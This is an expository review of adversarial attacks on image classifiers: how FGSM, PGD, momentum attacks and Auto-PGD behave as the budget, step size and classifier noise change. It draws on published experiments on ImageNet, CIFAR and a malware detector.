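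The attacker must also decide whether to average losses or probabilities over the random draws. Many randomised classifiers average the predicted probabilities over several draws before choosing a class, and Sitawarin and colleagues point out that averaging the losses does not match this procedure. Suppose the correct class gets a probability of 0.9 on half the draws and 0.01 on the rest. The average cross-entropy loss is 2.36, but the loss of the average probability, 0.455, is only 0.79. A few draws with very high loss can therefore dominate the average loss even when the final prediction is fairly secure.

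### How noise smooths small peaks

Averaging over noise removes fine detail from the loss. Take a ripple cos(ωx), where ω is 2π divided by the distance between peaks. Then

E[cos(ω(x + σz))] = cos(ωx) · exp(−σ²ω²/2)

When the cosine of the sum is expanded, the part with sin(ωσz) averages to zero because z is symmetric, and the average of cos(ωσz) is exp(−σ²ω²/2). Noise therefore multiplies the height of the peaks by this factor without moving them. With σ = 4, a ripple of period 8 keeps 0.7% of its height, while one of period 40 keeps 82%.

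Averaging the loss over random noise can remove local optima that would trap an attack. In an invented example, the loss along one coordinate rises by 0.1t + 0.3 sin(2πt/8). An attack that starts from zero and takes very small steps stops at the first peak, near t = 2.6, where the loss has risen by 0.53. Noise with σ = 4 flattens the ripple almost completely, so the average loss keeps rising up to a budget of 8, for a gain of 0.8. Averaging can also help an attack that takes one large step. If the ripple had the opposite sign, the gradient at zero would point the wrong way and FGSM would follow it to −8, but the gradient of the average loss would point the right way.

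Optimisation methods use this effect deliberately. *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)* (2023) analyses smoothed gradients as a way to avoid local minima, where a larger σ removes more detail. The classical method described in *Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy* starts with a large σ and gradually reduces it, so that the search ends on the original function. An attacker cannot follow that schedule on a randomised classifier's own loss, because the defender has fixed σ.

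Smoothing barely lowers a peak that appears only when thousands of pixels move together. Independent noise in each pixel moves an image by about σ in Euclidean length along any one direction, while an FGSM step has a length of ε√d. On a 32×32 colour image, noise with σ = 4 changes the average advance t by only 4/√3072, or about 0.07, so a ripple of period 8 in t would keep 99.8% of its height. The figure of 0.7% applies to a ripple that depends on a single pixel or whose peaks are 8 apart in Euclidean length. Pixel noise therefore smooths narrow features, but probably not the broad curve that makes an FGSM step overshoot.

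### Wrong signs from single gradients

The random gradients are correct on average, but a sign attack that uses one draw per step takes the sign before any averaging. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, studied this problem in network training, where the noise comes from the choice of training examples. They prove that the probability of a wrong sign in a coordinate is at most σ_g/|g|, where g is the coordinate's average gradient and σ_g is the standard deviation of a single sample. The bound is uninformative when σ_g is larger than |g|, which is where errors are most common.

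The quadratic example shows how common wrong-sign gradients can be. Suppose the quadratic is the loss in a single coordinate t, and the classifier adds noise u, uniform between −8 and 8. One sampled gradient is then 0.5 − 0.1(t + u), which is negative when u exceeds 5 − t. The average gradient is still 0.5 − 0.1t, so below t = 5 a negative sample has the wrong sign. This happens in 3/16 of draws (19%) at t = 0 and 7/16 (44%) at t = 4. The average loss is the original curve lowered by a constant 1.07, so its peak is still at 5. The noise therefore makes sampled gradients unreliable without removing the overshoot, and an attacker who knew the exact average gradient at t = 0 would still step past the peak to 8.

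(The example concerns signs, not success rates. Noise this wide would by itself make the classifier wrong on 28% of draws at any t between 0 and 8.)

Averaging n independent draws divides the standard deviation of the gradient by √n. One draw has a standard deviation of 0.46, and 16 draws reduce it to 0.115. At t = 4, where the mean gradient is 0.1, the average of 16 draws has the wrong sign about 19% of the time, compared with 44% for a single draw. The attacker needs more draws as the mean gradient shrinks, and at t = 4.5 it takes 64 to reach the same error rate. In an attack on a classifier with Gaussian noise, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) used 1,000 draws at each of 20 steps, which cuts the standard deviation by a factor of about 32. *DRIFT* (2025) reports lower accuracy at every budget as the attacker goes from 5 to 20 draws per step.

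The attacker cannot remove all the randomness by taking more draws, because the classifier makes its own draws when it labels the attacked input. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, analyse this mismatch for a linear classifier with random parameters or inputs. An attack succeeds if its length exceeds the distance to the decision boundary divided by the cosine of the angle between the attack direction and the best direction for the classifier's current draw. An angle of 60° doubles the length the attack needs, and at 90° or more no length is enough. In simulations with 1,000-dimensional random gradients, the expected angle grew with the variance of the gradients and fell as the length of their mean vector increased.

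In a linear model, noise always makes a longer step more useful, but this can change when the loss is curved. Däubener and Fischer extend their result to curved classifiers, where an attack may fail even though it is long enough to cross the boundary. They explain in a footnote that there may be another region of the correct class beyond the region of the wrong one. An attack overshoots when it is long enough to end in that second region.

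### Averaging draws or taking smaller steps

An attacker with a fixed number of gradient computations can average many draws at each of a few steps or use one draw at each of many steps. For a smooth, convex objective and a suitable step size, a standard result cited by Sitawarin and colleagues gives an error of order 1/T + σ_g/√T after T steps, where σ_g is now the standard deviation of the whole gradient estimate. With n draws per step, the noise term becomes σ_g/√(nT), so it depends only on the total number of gradients. The 1/T term favours more steps. This result is only a rough guide to sign attacks, because the losses of deep networks do not satisfy these conditions and the result covers ordinary gradient steps.

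In the single-coordinate example, a sign step that uses one draw moves t by α(5 − t)/8 on average, because the sign is more likely to be correct farther from the peak. Each step therefore multiplies the expected gap to the peak by 1 − α/8. But every step has length α whatever the size of the gradient, so the attack never settles on the peak. If y is the gap, one step changes the expected y² by α² − αy²/4, which is zero when y² = 4α. The average loss then stays about 0.2α below its peak, ignoring the limits of the box.

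With steps of 1, the shortfall is 0.2. Averaging 16 draws per step lowers it to about 0.05, and so does keeping one draw and reducing the step size to ¼. In this case, reducing the expected gap from 5 to 1 takes about 51 gradients with the smaller steps and at least 64 with averaging, which needs at least four steps of 16 gradients each. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, describe the effect of small steps as an implicit average across iterations, and use it to explain why ordinary PGD with small steps can defeat many randomised classifiers without EOT.

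Small steps cannot replace averaging if the noise is strongly skewed. Suppose a sampled gradient is −0.1 with probability 0.9 and +2 with probability 0.1. The average is +0.11, so the coordinate should increase, but a single draw has the wrong sign 90% of the time. With smaller steps, the coordinate still moves the wrong way on average, but more slowly. If the attacker averages 16 draws before taking the sign, one large value is enough to make the result positive, and the error rate falls to 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%.

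*Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise in Non-Convex Optimization* (2025) gives a general bound for sign steps that reflects this danger. One term in the bound grows with the step size and another with the gradient noise. Smaller steps reduce only the first term, but averaging more draws reduces the noise term. The bound is more pessimistic than the calculation for the quadratic example, where small steps were enough, because it covers skewed noise as well as symmetric noise.

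### What the theory predicts for large and small steps

Noise should help a step that overshoots if it reduces the net advance by the right amount. A random start reduces the advance through clipping, and wrong signs can reduce it on a randomised classifier. Suppose noise independently flips the signs of a share p of the coordinates and leaves the loss along the FGSM line unchanged. The net advance is then α(1 − 2p). In the quadratic example, with coordinates moving together, a step of 8 succeeds if p is between about 5% and 33%. If p is lower, the step still overshoots, and if p is higher, it doesn't advance far enough.

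Sign errors mostly affect coordinates with small average gradients. Bernstein and colleagues warn that sign steps can push many such coordinates in highly curved directions, which is one way to overshoot. Random signs make the joint movements of these coordinates cancel, so the attack could avoid much of the harmful curvature while losing little of the linear gain. Random signs do not help if the loss curves separately along each coordinate, because curvature then has the same effect on a move of −8 as on a move of +8.

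Attacks with small steps have less to gain from noise, because an attack that already lands near the peak does not need a shorter step, and every wrong sign wastes part of the step. A small single step from a random start is mostly noise. At α = ε/4, the mean advance is 0.23ε, while the root-mean-square change is 0.60ε. Noise should help small-step attacks only where it smooths away a local peak or starts the search in a better place. It should harm them most when they have few steps to average out the errors.

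In theory, noise can therefore either strengthen or weaken an attack, depending on how often the signs are wrong in a real network, how wide its small peaks are and how much of its curvature comes from coordinates moving together. To separate the shortening of the step from the other effects of noise, an experiment has to compare the noisy step with a noiseless step of the same mean advance. On a randomised classifier, it also has to vary the step size and the number of draws separately, because a smaller step can reduce both overshoot and the effect of gradient noise.

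## Experiments on ordinary networks as the budget grows

An ordinary network is trained only on unaltered images, so it hasn't adapted to any attack, and any weakening of FGSM at larger budgets must come from the attack itself. As the budget grew, FGSM's success fell in some published experiments, stayed nearly level in others and kept rising in the rest.

### An early fall on Inception v3

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) tested attacks on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, at budgets from 1 to 40 on the 0–255 scale. It compared FGSM, the basic iterative method and a new momentum version of that method on 1,000 images that the network classified correctly. Both iterative attacks moved each pixel by 1 per step and took more steps at larger budgets.

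As the budget grew, the iterative attacks soon succeeded on every image, while FGSM's success rate fell at large budgets. Dong and colleagues plot these curves but give exact rates only for a budget of 16. At that budget, FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of the images, and both iterative attacks, run for ten steps, succeeded on 100%.

They also tested the images they had attacked on Inception v3 against ResNet-152, another ImageNet network. The success rate of all three attacks on ResNet-152 rose roughly in proportion to the budget. So as FGSM's budget grew, Inception v3's accuracy began to recover while ResNet-152's kept falling on the same images.

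### How the momentum attack works

The momentum attack keeps a running total of past gradients, g, and steps along the sign of that total:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The total starts at zero, and μ is the share of it that carries over to the next step. With μ = 0 the attack is the basic iterative method, and with μ = 1 every past gradient counts equally. The attack has to divide each gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its entries because gradients vary widely in size from step to step. Dong and colleagues tried values of μ from 0 to 2 and found that the attack transferred best to other networks when μ was near 1.

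Momentum can carry an attack past a peak. In the quadratic example, the loss peaks at 5 and the classifier is correct at 8. If the attack divides a budget of 8 into ten steps of 0.8, the first seven gradients are positive and the last three are too few to reverse the accumulated total, so the attack ends at 8, where FGSM also fails. On Inception v3, however, the momentum attack succeeded on every image, including the 27.7% that FGSM missed. On those images, it must have ended outside FGSM's corner of the box, so recomputing the gradient changed the attack's direction and not just its length.

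### Sweeps in which FGSM stayed level or kept improving

Kurakin and colleagues had already attacked Inception v3 at budgets from 2 to 128, using 50,000 ImageNet images, in the paper that introduced the basic iterative method. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budget. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to a budget of 32 and fell slowly to almost zero at 128. They suggest that it fell at large budgets because the changes destroy the content of the image, so that even people can't recognise it. The basic iterative method stopped improving at a budget of about 48.

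Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give exact figures for smaller budgets. FGSM became slightly more effective with each increase in budget, lowering accuracy from 40.7% at a budget of 2 to 36.7% at 16. They also tested a single-step attack that moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely. Under this attack, accuracy rose from 27.2% at a budget of 8 to 29.5% at 16. The difference is about 1,150 images, far too many to be chance, and a deeper version of the network showed a similar rise. Both attacks were tested on the same architecture, with the same images and budgets, although the networks came from separate training runs. Whether a single-step attack weakens at larger budgets can therefore depend on which class's loss the attacker differentiates.

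In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders*, Mandal (2023) found that FGSM improved much more as the budget grew. Mandal attacked VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 91.0% at a budget of 0.1 to 40.5% at 0.5 and 5.3% at 1.0. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 47.5% to 18.9% and 4.4% at the same budgets. Accuracy did not rise at any point on either dataset up to the largest budget, 1.5.

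Even so, FGSM was a poor attack on MNIST, leaving accuracy at 40.5% with a budget of 0.5. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that budget lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier can give that grey image only one label, so the best possible attack would leave accuracy at little more than 10%.

### A recent comparison of two architectures

In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) studied image compression as a defence, but they also attacked two undefended networks. These were ResNet50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The test set was Imagenette, 3,925 images from ten easily recognised ImageNet classes.

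The table combines their FGSM results with the single-step results of Kurakin and colleagues. Budgets are on the 0–255 scale, and the entries are accuracies under attack, so a rise from left to right means the attack got weaker.

| Network and attack | Clean | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | – | 36.7% |
| Inception v3, towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | – | 29.5% |
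| ResNet50, FGSM | 99.8% | 92.3% | 92.2% | 92.9% | 93.7% | – |
| ViT-B/16, FGSM | 99.9% | 91.1% | 86.5% | 83.1% | 82.3% | – |

On ResNet50, FGSM weakened steadily as the budget grew from 4 to 12. The model misclassified at least 1.5% of the images, or about 59, at a budget of 4 but classified them correctly again at 12. On the transformer, FGSM got stronger with each increase in budget.

Most of FGSM's failures on ResNet50 had little to do with the fall in its success rate. At a budget of 8, FGSM left accuracy at 92.9%, while ten steps of the basic iterative method lowered it to 4.0%. So for at least 88.9% of the images, an adversarial version existed that FGSM did not find. At a budget of 4, the network misclassified only 7.8% of the images FGSM had perturbed, so at most 7.8% can have been wrong at 4 and right at 12. But the success rate could have peaked below 2, the smallest budget tested,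 in which case FGSM may have overshot on many more images.

ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 are both designs several years older than the study, and the newest image models may behave differently.

### Dataset, architecture or range of budgets

Räber and colleagues used the same images, budgets and attack code for both networks, so a difference between the networks must explain why FGSM weakened on only one of them. Architecture is the obvious candidate, but the two sets of pretrained weights may also come from different training methods.

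Two networks with the same architecture can respond quite differently to FGSM. At a budget of 16, Dong and colleagues fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of correctly classified images. The accuracies that Kurakin and colleagues give for the same architecture imply a success rate of about 52%. The two groups selected their images differently, and their trained weights or attack code may also have differed.

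The range of budgets helps explain why Mandal saw no fall. The smallest budget in that sweep, 0.1, is 25.5 on the 0–255 scale, more than twice the largest budget Räber and colleagues used, so the sweep would have missed any temporary recovery in accuracy below 25.5. The largest changes destroyed the images, and Mandal notes that they corrupt the meaning of the labels. FGSM could weaken at moderate budgets and strengthen again at very large ones, in which case a sweep covering only part of the range would find only one of these trends.

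The dataset may also matter. Räber and colleagues repeated the attacks on 1,000 images from the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes rather than Imagenette's ten. Both networks had a clean accuracy of only about 80% on these images. They report the same general trends as on Imagenette, but with a more noticeable fall in accuracy as the budget grew. Their comparison mainly concerns networks defended by compression, so it doesn't show whether the choice of images affects FGSM's weakening on the undefended ResNet50.

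### How well a failure of linearity explains the fall

Dong and colleagues attribute FGSM's fall mainly to its assumption that the decision boundary is linear near the image, which stops being reasonable for large changes. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, tested a linear prediction directly. For each MNIST test image, they used the gradients of the class scores to predict how large a change would produce an error, and compared the prediction with the size actually needed. The two agreed closely when the required change was small. (This test moved images along the gradient itself, not along its sign.)

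Cubuk and colleagues also measured how much FGSM reduced the accuracy of ImageNet networks. The drop grew almost in proportion to the budget up to 0.2 on the 0–255 scale, where it reached 10 to 25 percentage points. They attribute this growth to the many images whose top two class scores are nearly equal, so that a tiny change reverses their order. At larger budgets the drop levelled off. If the class scores were linear, it would keep growing until FGSM fooled the network on every image.

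The smallest budget Dong and colleagues used was 1, five times the limit of that proportional growth. Linearity had therefore probably begun to fail at budgets well below those at which FGSM's success fell. Once linearity fails, success can fall, but we can't tell from this at what budget it will begin to fall, or whether it will level off instead. Similarly, *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that in vision transformers fine-tuned on attacked images, FGSM perturbations became less similar to those of PGD, and weaker, as the budget grew.

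The transfer results help to rule out some other causes of the fall. The attack's success kept rising on ResNet-152, which received the same clipped images as Inception v3. If clipping or loss of image content had made the attack weaker in general, its success should have fallen on ResNet-152 too. The fall seems to depend on how Inception v3's loss changes along the direction of its own gradient, as expected if curvature is the cause. Coordinates with tiny gradients remain a possible cause, because Dong and colleagues did not test the attack with those coordinates held fixed.

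A gradient that rounds to zero doesn't explain the fall either, since it would make FGSM fail at every budget. Zero gradients at the clean images probably don't explain the level curves on Inception v3. At a budget of 16, Kurakin and colleagues found that the basic iterative method left accuracy at 25.9%, while an iterative attack towards the least likely class left only 0.7%. The basic iterative method therefore missed adversarial versions of at least a quarter of the images. But in their earlier sweep, FGSM lowered Inception v3's accuracy almost to zero at a budget of 128, which couldn't have happened if a quarter of the clean images had gradients of exactly zero. If the two Inception v3 networks behaved alike, the basic iterative method must have stalled for some other reason, or reached zero gradients only after leaving the clean image.

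### Why a single step can transfer better than many

Iterative attacks are much stronger than FGSM on the network used to compute the gradient, but often weaker on other networks. Dong and colleagues found that, at a budget of 16, images computed on Inception v3 fooled ResNet-152 in 25.3% of cases with FGSM, 16.2% with the basic iterative method and 35.6% with the momentum attack. As the number of steps rose from one to ten, images from the basic iterative method fooled other networks less and less often, while the momentum attack kept a high success rate.

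A single step often, but not always, transfers better than plain iteration. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, tested transfer between four ordinarily trained ImageNet networks at the same budget. FGSM beat the basic iterative method in 9 of the 12 pairings, and the momentum attack beat both in all 12.

The size of the advantage also depends on how transfer is measured. Kurakin and colleagues computed attacks on one Inception v3 network and tested them on another trained from different initial weights. Of the images that fooled the first network, 56% also fooled the second with FGSM, compared with 46% for the basic iterative method. Across all attacked images, however, the second network's error rate was 52% with FGSM and 51% with the iterative method. The iterative method fooled the first network on more images, which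 nearly made up for the smaller share that transferred.

The usual explanation is overfitting. An iterative attack can move into a small region of high loss that exists only in the source network, and an image from that region need not fool a different network. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, so it can't follow such local features of the loss. Dong and colleagues argue that momentum helps the attack escape these regions, and they found that successive steps pointed in more similar directions when the attack used momentum.

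They also mention that the length of the change may be a simpler explanation. An iterative attack that moves some coordinates back and forth ends closer to the original image than FGSM does, while steadier steps produce a longer change. If it takes a longer change to cause an error in another network, FGSM and momentum would have an advantage even without overfitting.

Yin and colleagues' results for randomly started attacks are consistent with the effect of length. Adding a random start to the basic iterative method made transfer worse in all 12 pairings. The attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget ε. If the gradient signs never changed, it would move by the full ε when started from the clean image, but by only 0.75ε on average when started from a random point in the box. Success on the source networks stayed above 97%, so the random start reduced success almost entirely on the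 other networks.

### Transfer to a malware detector

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, found the same advantage for FGSM on a very different target. They trained a small neural network to imitate a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest separated malicious from harmless Windows programs, using 30 numerical features of each file. Alevcan and colleagues attacked the neural network and applied the altered features of 1,195 test files to the forest. (They did not turn the altered features back into working programs.)

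FGSM's success rate peaked at 52.89% and ten-step PGD's at 45.19%. Both figures include files that the forest misclassified without an attack, which made up 11.8% of the test set.

| Budget (ε, in standard deviations of a feature) | FGSM success | PGD success | Length of PGD's change relative to FGSM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% | 0.793 |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% | 0.782 |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% | 0.775 |
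| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% | 0.770 |

Alevcan and colleagues write that the success of both attacks increases with the budget, but in their results FGSM's success peaks at a budget of 0.15. At 0.20, FGSM succeeds on only about two fewer files, so the drop is better evidence that it had levelled off than that it had overshot.

They attribute FGSM's advantage to overfitting, but the length of the change accounts for part of it. At a budget of 0.10, FGSM's success rate was 45.4% and PGD's was 36.2%. PGD's change at that budget was about as long as FGSM's at 0.078, where FGSM's success rate would be about 40%, so length explains more than half of the gap. At 0.20, length explains none of the gap, because FGSM's success rate had already levelled off by 0.15.

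Alevcan and colleagues' direct evidence for overfitting is doubtful. They report a transferability score, an attack's success on the forest divided by its success on the neural network. Dividing the success on the forest by this score gives about 66% success on the neural network for both attacks at every budget from 0.01 to 0.20. Yet they say that success on the neural network rises with the budget and that PGD loses more of its success in transfer than FGSM. The two statements can't both be right if the scores are correct, and an attack is unlikely to do equally well on a network at budgets that differ by a factor of 20. The higher success of FGSM on the forest doesn't depend on these scores, but the claim that PGD overfitted the neural network does.

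## Experiments on iterative attacks as the step size changes

An iterative attack that overshoots can turn back, but how well it recovers depends on its step size α.

### Steps that are too short or too long

An attack that starts from the clean image and takes T steps of size α cannot move any coordinate by more than Tα. With 40 steps of ε/100, no coordinate gets farther than 0.4ε, so the attack never reaches most of the box. After a random start, a coordinate may have to cross the whole box, which takes 2ε/α steps. The seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 has a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, so a coordinate can travel at most 14 of the 16 units between its limits. About one coordinate in eight therefore starts too low to reach its upper limit, even if the gradient for that coordinate is positive at every step.

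Long steps cross the box easily but, as in the quadratic example, they can carry the attack back and forth past a peak. In the extreme case, α = 2ε, each step is as long as the box is wide and moves every coordinate with a non-zero gradient to one of its limits. The attack therefore tests only corners, as FGSM normally does, but unlike FGSM it can test a different corner at each step.

### Step-size sweeps from 2020

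Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, ran PGD with step sizes of ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/75 on several networks and with several budgets. They found that ε/10 worked best on average when the budget limits the change to each coordinate. Every run had 150 steps, which even at ε/75 is just enough to move a coordinate from one limit to the other.

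In a second 2020 paper, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein compared fewer step sizes on many more networks. They attacked 43 published networks with steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, using five random starts of 100 steps each. The table gives the accuracy of five of these networks under PGD. Carmon2019 is a CIFAR-10 network that Carmon and colleagues trained on attacked images using extra unlabelled data. The last two rows are defences by other groups: an ensemble of three networks and a network trained with a method called feature scattering.

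| Network | α = ε/10 | α = ε/4 | α = 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.75% | 90.88% | 91.97% |
| Carmon2019, CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 61.86% | 63.15% |
| Ensemble of three networks, CIFAR-10 | 7.27% | 5.96% | 17.23% |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% |

On the first three networks, accuracy differed by at most 0.15 percentage points between steps of ε/10 and ε/4, and was 1 to 2 points higher with the longest step. Overshoot therefore weakened the attack only slightly when the attacker could compute 500 gradients per image. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD fooled 42.3% of the images with steps of ε/4 and 40.7% with steps of 2ε, even though the longer steps reached only corners.

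The ensemble was much more sensitive to step size, and steps of 2ε left nearly three times as many images correctly classified as steps of ε/4. The longest step was the best of the three by more than nine points on the feature-scattering network, and was also the best on 11 of the other 42 networks. Croce and Hein suggest that defences of this kind make the loss unsuitable for gradient-based search, so that PGD with very long steps works better as an informed random search. Overshoot can also help the attacker because a long step can pass over a small peak that would trap a short one.

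PGD can be a weak attack even with the best step size. On the feature-scattering network, a combination of four attacks lowered accuracy to 36.64%, so PGD with steps of 2ε failed to find adversarial examples that exist for at least a fifth of the images.

Changing the step size has no effect if the gradient has rounded to zero. In their paper on the boundary attack, Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network whose class scores were so large that this happened. PGD left accuracy at 90.2% with steps of either ε/10 or ε/2. When they divided the class scores by a million, which doesn't change any prediction, accuracy fell to 12.9% with the smaller steps and 2.5% with the larger ones. An attacker who sees the same accuracy at every step size should therefore check for zero gradients before concluding that the network is robust.

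### Loops in fixed-step attacks

PGD with a fixed step size computes each point from the previous one alone, as long as the classifier is deterministic. If it returns to an earlier point, it therefore repeats the same steps for ever. Doldo and colleagues use this to stop attacks early. After each step, their algorithm checks whether the classifier is wrong. If the classifier is still right, the algorithm compares a short numerical fingerprint of the perturbation with those of all earlier perturbations and stops if it finds a match. Every point in the loop has by then failed to fool the classifier, so further steps cannot change the result.

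With α = ε/4 and a start at the clean image, each coordinate of the perturbation can take only nine values between −ε and ε, plus a few more if clipping to the valid pixel range stops it elsewhere. The number of possible perturbations is therefore finite, so the attack must eventually loop. But that number is about 9³⁰⁷² for a 32×32 colour image, so only an experiment can show whether loops appear within a practical number of steps.

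Doldo and colleagues ran that experiment on 12 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. Five classify ImageNet photographs, three classify CIFAR-10 images, and four classify CIFAR-100 images, which are like CIFAR-10's but come in 100 classes. The budget ε was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others, with steps of ε/4 and a maximum of 1,000 steps per image. Stopping at loops gave the same robust accuracy on all 12 networks and saved between 1.7% and 96% of the steps. These savings come from loops alone, because the ordinary attack also stopped as soon as it fooled the network.

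On four of the five ImageNet networks, the median attack on an image that survived stopped after 72 to 88 steps, and on the fifth it stopped after 578. Attacks on two CIFAR-100 networks hardly looped, and at least half of those on surviving images ran for the full 1,000 steps. Searching for loops slowed the attack on these two networks by up to 2%.

Loops do not seem to be the reason attacks fail. On every network, the median successful attack took only two or three steps, and the mean was never more than eight. Doldo and colleagues also report that raising the maximum from 500 steps to 1,000 on the seven CIFAR networks lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, even on the two networks with very few loops. The attack had therefore stopped finding new adversarial images long before most of its runs could loop.

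### Where the loops are

Doldo and colleagues observed loops only on the edge of the budget. They suggest that the attack is often moving towards a peak outside the budget. The gradient would then keep pushing the image past the edge and projection would keep returning it, so the attack would move back and forth along the edge without getting any closer to the peak.

This is evidence that attacks don't usually stall because they are cycling around a peak inside the box, as the attack with a step size of 2 does in the quadratic example. That attack never touches the edge, so if such peaks were the usual cause, loops inside the box should have been common.

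An image counts as being on the edge once a single coordinate has reached its limit, so the other coordinates may still be overshooting. In one example on Carmon2019, the attack ended in a two-point loop in which the cosine similarity of successive gradient signs was about 0.7. None of the gradient entries were zero, so this similarity means that roughly 85% of the signs stayed the same and 15% changed at every step. A coordinate whose gradient sign never changes must be at its limit, or it would keep moving. The remaining 15% moved back and forth, each stepping past the value at which its own gradient changes sign.

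Some overshoot therefore remains at the edge, but it affects only a minority of coordinates, and each moves by only a quarter of the budget. This is much milder than an FGSM step that carries every coordinate past the peak. Shorter steps would bring the attack closer to the point of highest loss on that part of the edge, although the classifier might still be correct at that point.

The absence of interior loops in the 12 networks is also weak evidence about ordinary networks, because all 12 had been trained or built to resist attacks, and adversarial training tends to reduce curvature. An attack on an ordinary ImageNet network succeeds after a median of three steps, which leaves little time for a loop to form.

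### Why a randomised classifier breaks the loop argument

When an attack targets a randomised classifier, each step depends on the classifier's random draw as well as on the current image. If the attack returns to an earlier image, a new draw can give a different gradient and lead to a different next image. The classifier may also label the same image correctly on one draw and wrongly on the next. An attacker who stops at the first repeated image could therefore be stopping too early and overestimate the classifier's robustness.

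Averaging the gradient over many draws makes the next step more predictable but doesn't restore the guarantee, because a coordinate's average gradient can still change sign from one average to the next if it is close to zero. The argument becomes valid again if the attacker uses the same draws at every step, which makes the classifier deterministic. However, a loop then proves only that the attack has failed against those draws.

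Noise can also free an attack from a loop without bringing it closer to a peak, because the steps stay the same length.

### How Auto-PGD changes its step size

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the attacker does not have to choose a step size. The attack starts with long steps, which explore the whole box, and shortens them when they stop working. The first step size is 2ε. Each update also keeps a quarter of the previous movement:

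zₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)) )

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75(zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

Here zₖ₊₁ is the point that ordinary PGD would move to. The update in the second line moves three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of the previous step, which is a form of momentum.

Momentum makes very long steps less extreme. Suppose a coordinate has just moved from −ε to ε, and its gradient now points back. With a step size of 2ε, ordinary PGD would return it to −ε. Momentum changes the move to −1.5ε + 0.5ε, which takes the coordinate to 0, a value that ordinary PGD with this step size could not reach after its first step. With steps of 2ε, momentum lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues from 46.46% to 44.99%, nearly as low as the accuracy under PGD with steps of ε/4.

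Auto-PGD reviews its progress at a series of checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack kept its step size at the last checkpoint and has not improved on its highest loss since then.

After halving the step size, the attack goes back to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. At the end, it outputs the best point it found rather than the last one.

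The conditions detect overshoot after it has happened. An attack that alternates between two points can raise the loss on at most half of its steps, so the first condition halves the step size. In a longer loop, the loss could rise on three steps and fall on the fourth, which just meets the 75% requirement. But the highest loss would no longer improve, so the second condition would apply.

Auto-PGD takes long steps for much of its run. Even if it halves the step size at all eight checkpoints, the step size only reaches ε/4 at iteration 57 of 100 and ends at ε/128.

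On a randomised classifier, noise affects Auto-PGD's checkpoints as well as its gradients. If the measured loss rose and fell purely by chance, it would rise on about half the steps, and Auto-PGD would shorten its steps even though they had not overshot. Croce and Hein use EOT on such classifiers, averaging 20 gradients at each step.

### Whether Auto-PGD beats a fixed step size

On the 43 networks, Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step attacks, using the three step sizes, each with and without momentum. Auto-PGD beat all six on 32 networks. Average accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the best fixed-step attack (steps of ε/4 with momentum). Auto-PGD lost mostly on networks where very long steps worked best. On the feature-scattering network, accuracy was 62.03% under Auto-PGD and 57.31% under ordinary PGD with steps of 2ε.

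Doldo and colleagues dispute Auto-PGD's advantage. They compared it with PGD using a fixed step size of ε/4 on the seven CIFAR networks, allowing each attack up to 500 steps per image. Fixed-step PGD lowered accuracy more than Auto-PGD on five of the seven. The table lists the networks by their RobustBench names and includes the share of steps that loop detection saved in the 1,000-step runs.

| Network | Images | Steps saved | Fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD | Difference (points) |
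|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving_edm | CIFAR-100 | 1.7% | 45.02% | 56.48% | +11.46 |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-100 | 95.6% | 38.93% | 38.46% | −0.47 |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 96.2% | 48.19% | 48.41% | +0.22 |
| Improving_trades | CIFAR-100 | 1.7% | 40.30% | 51.01% | +10.71 |
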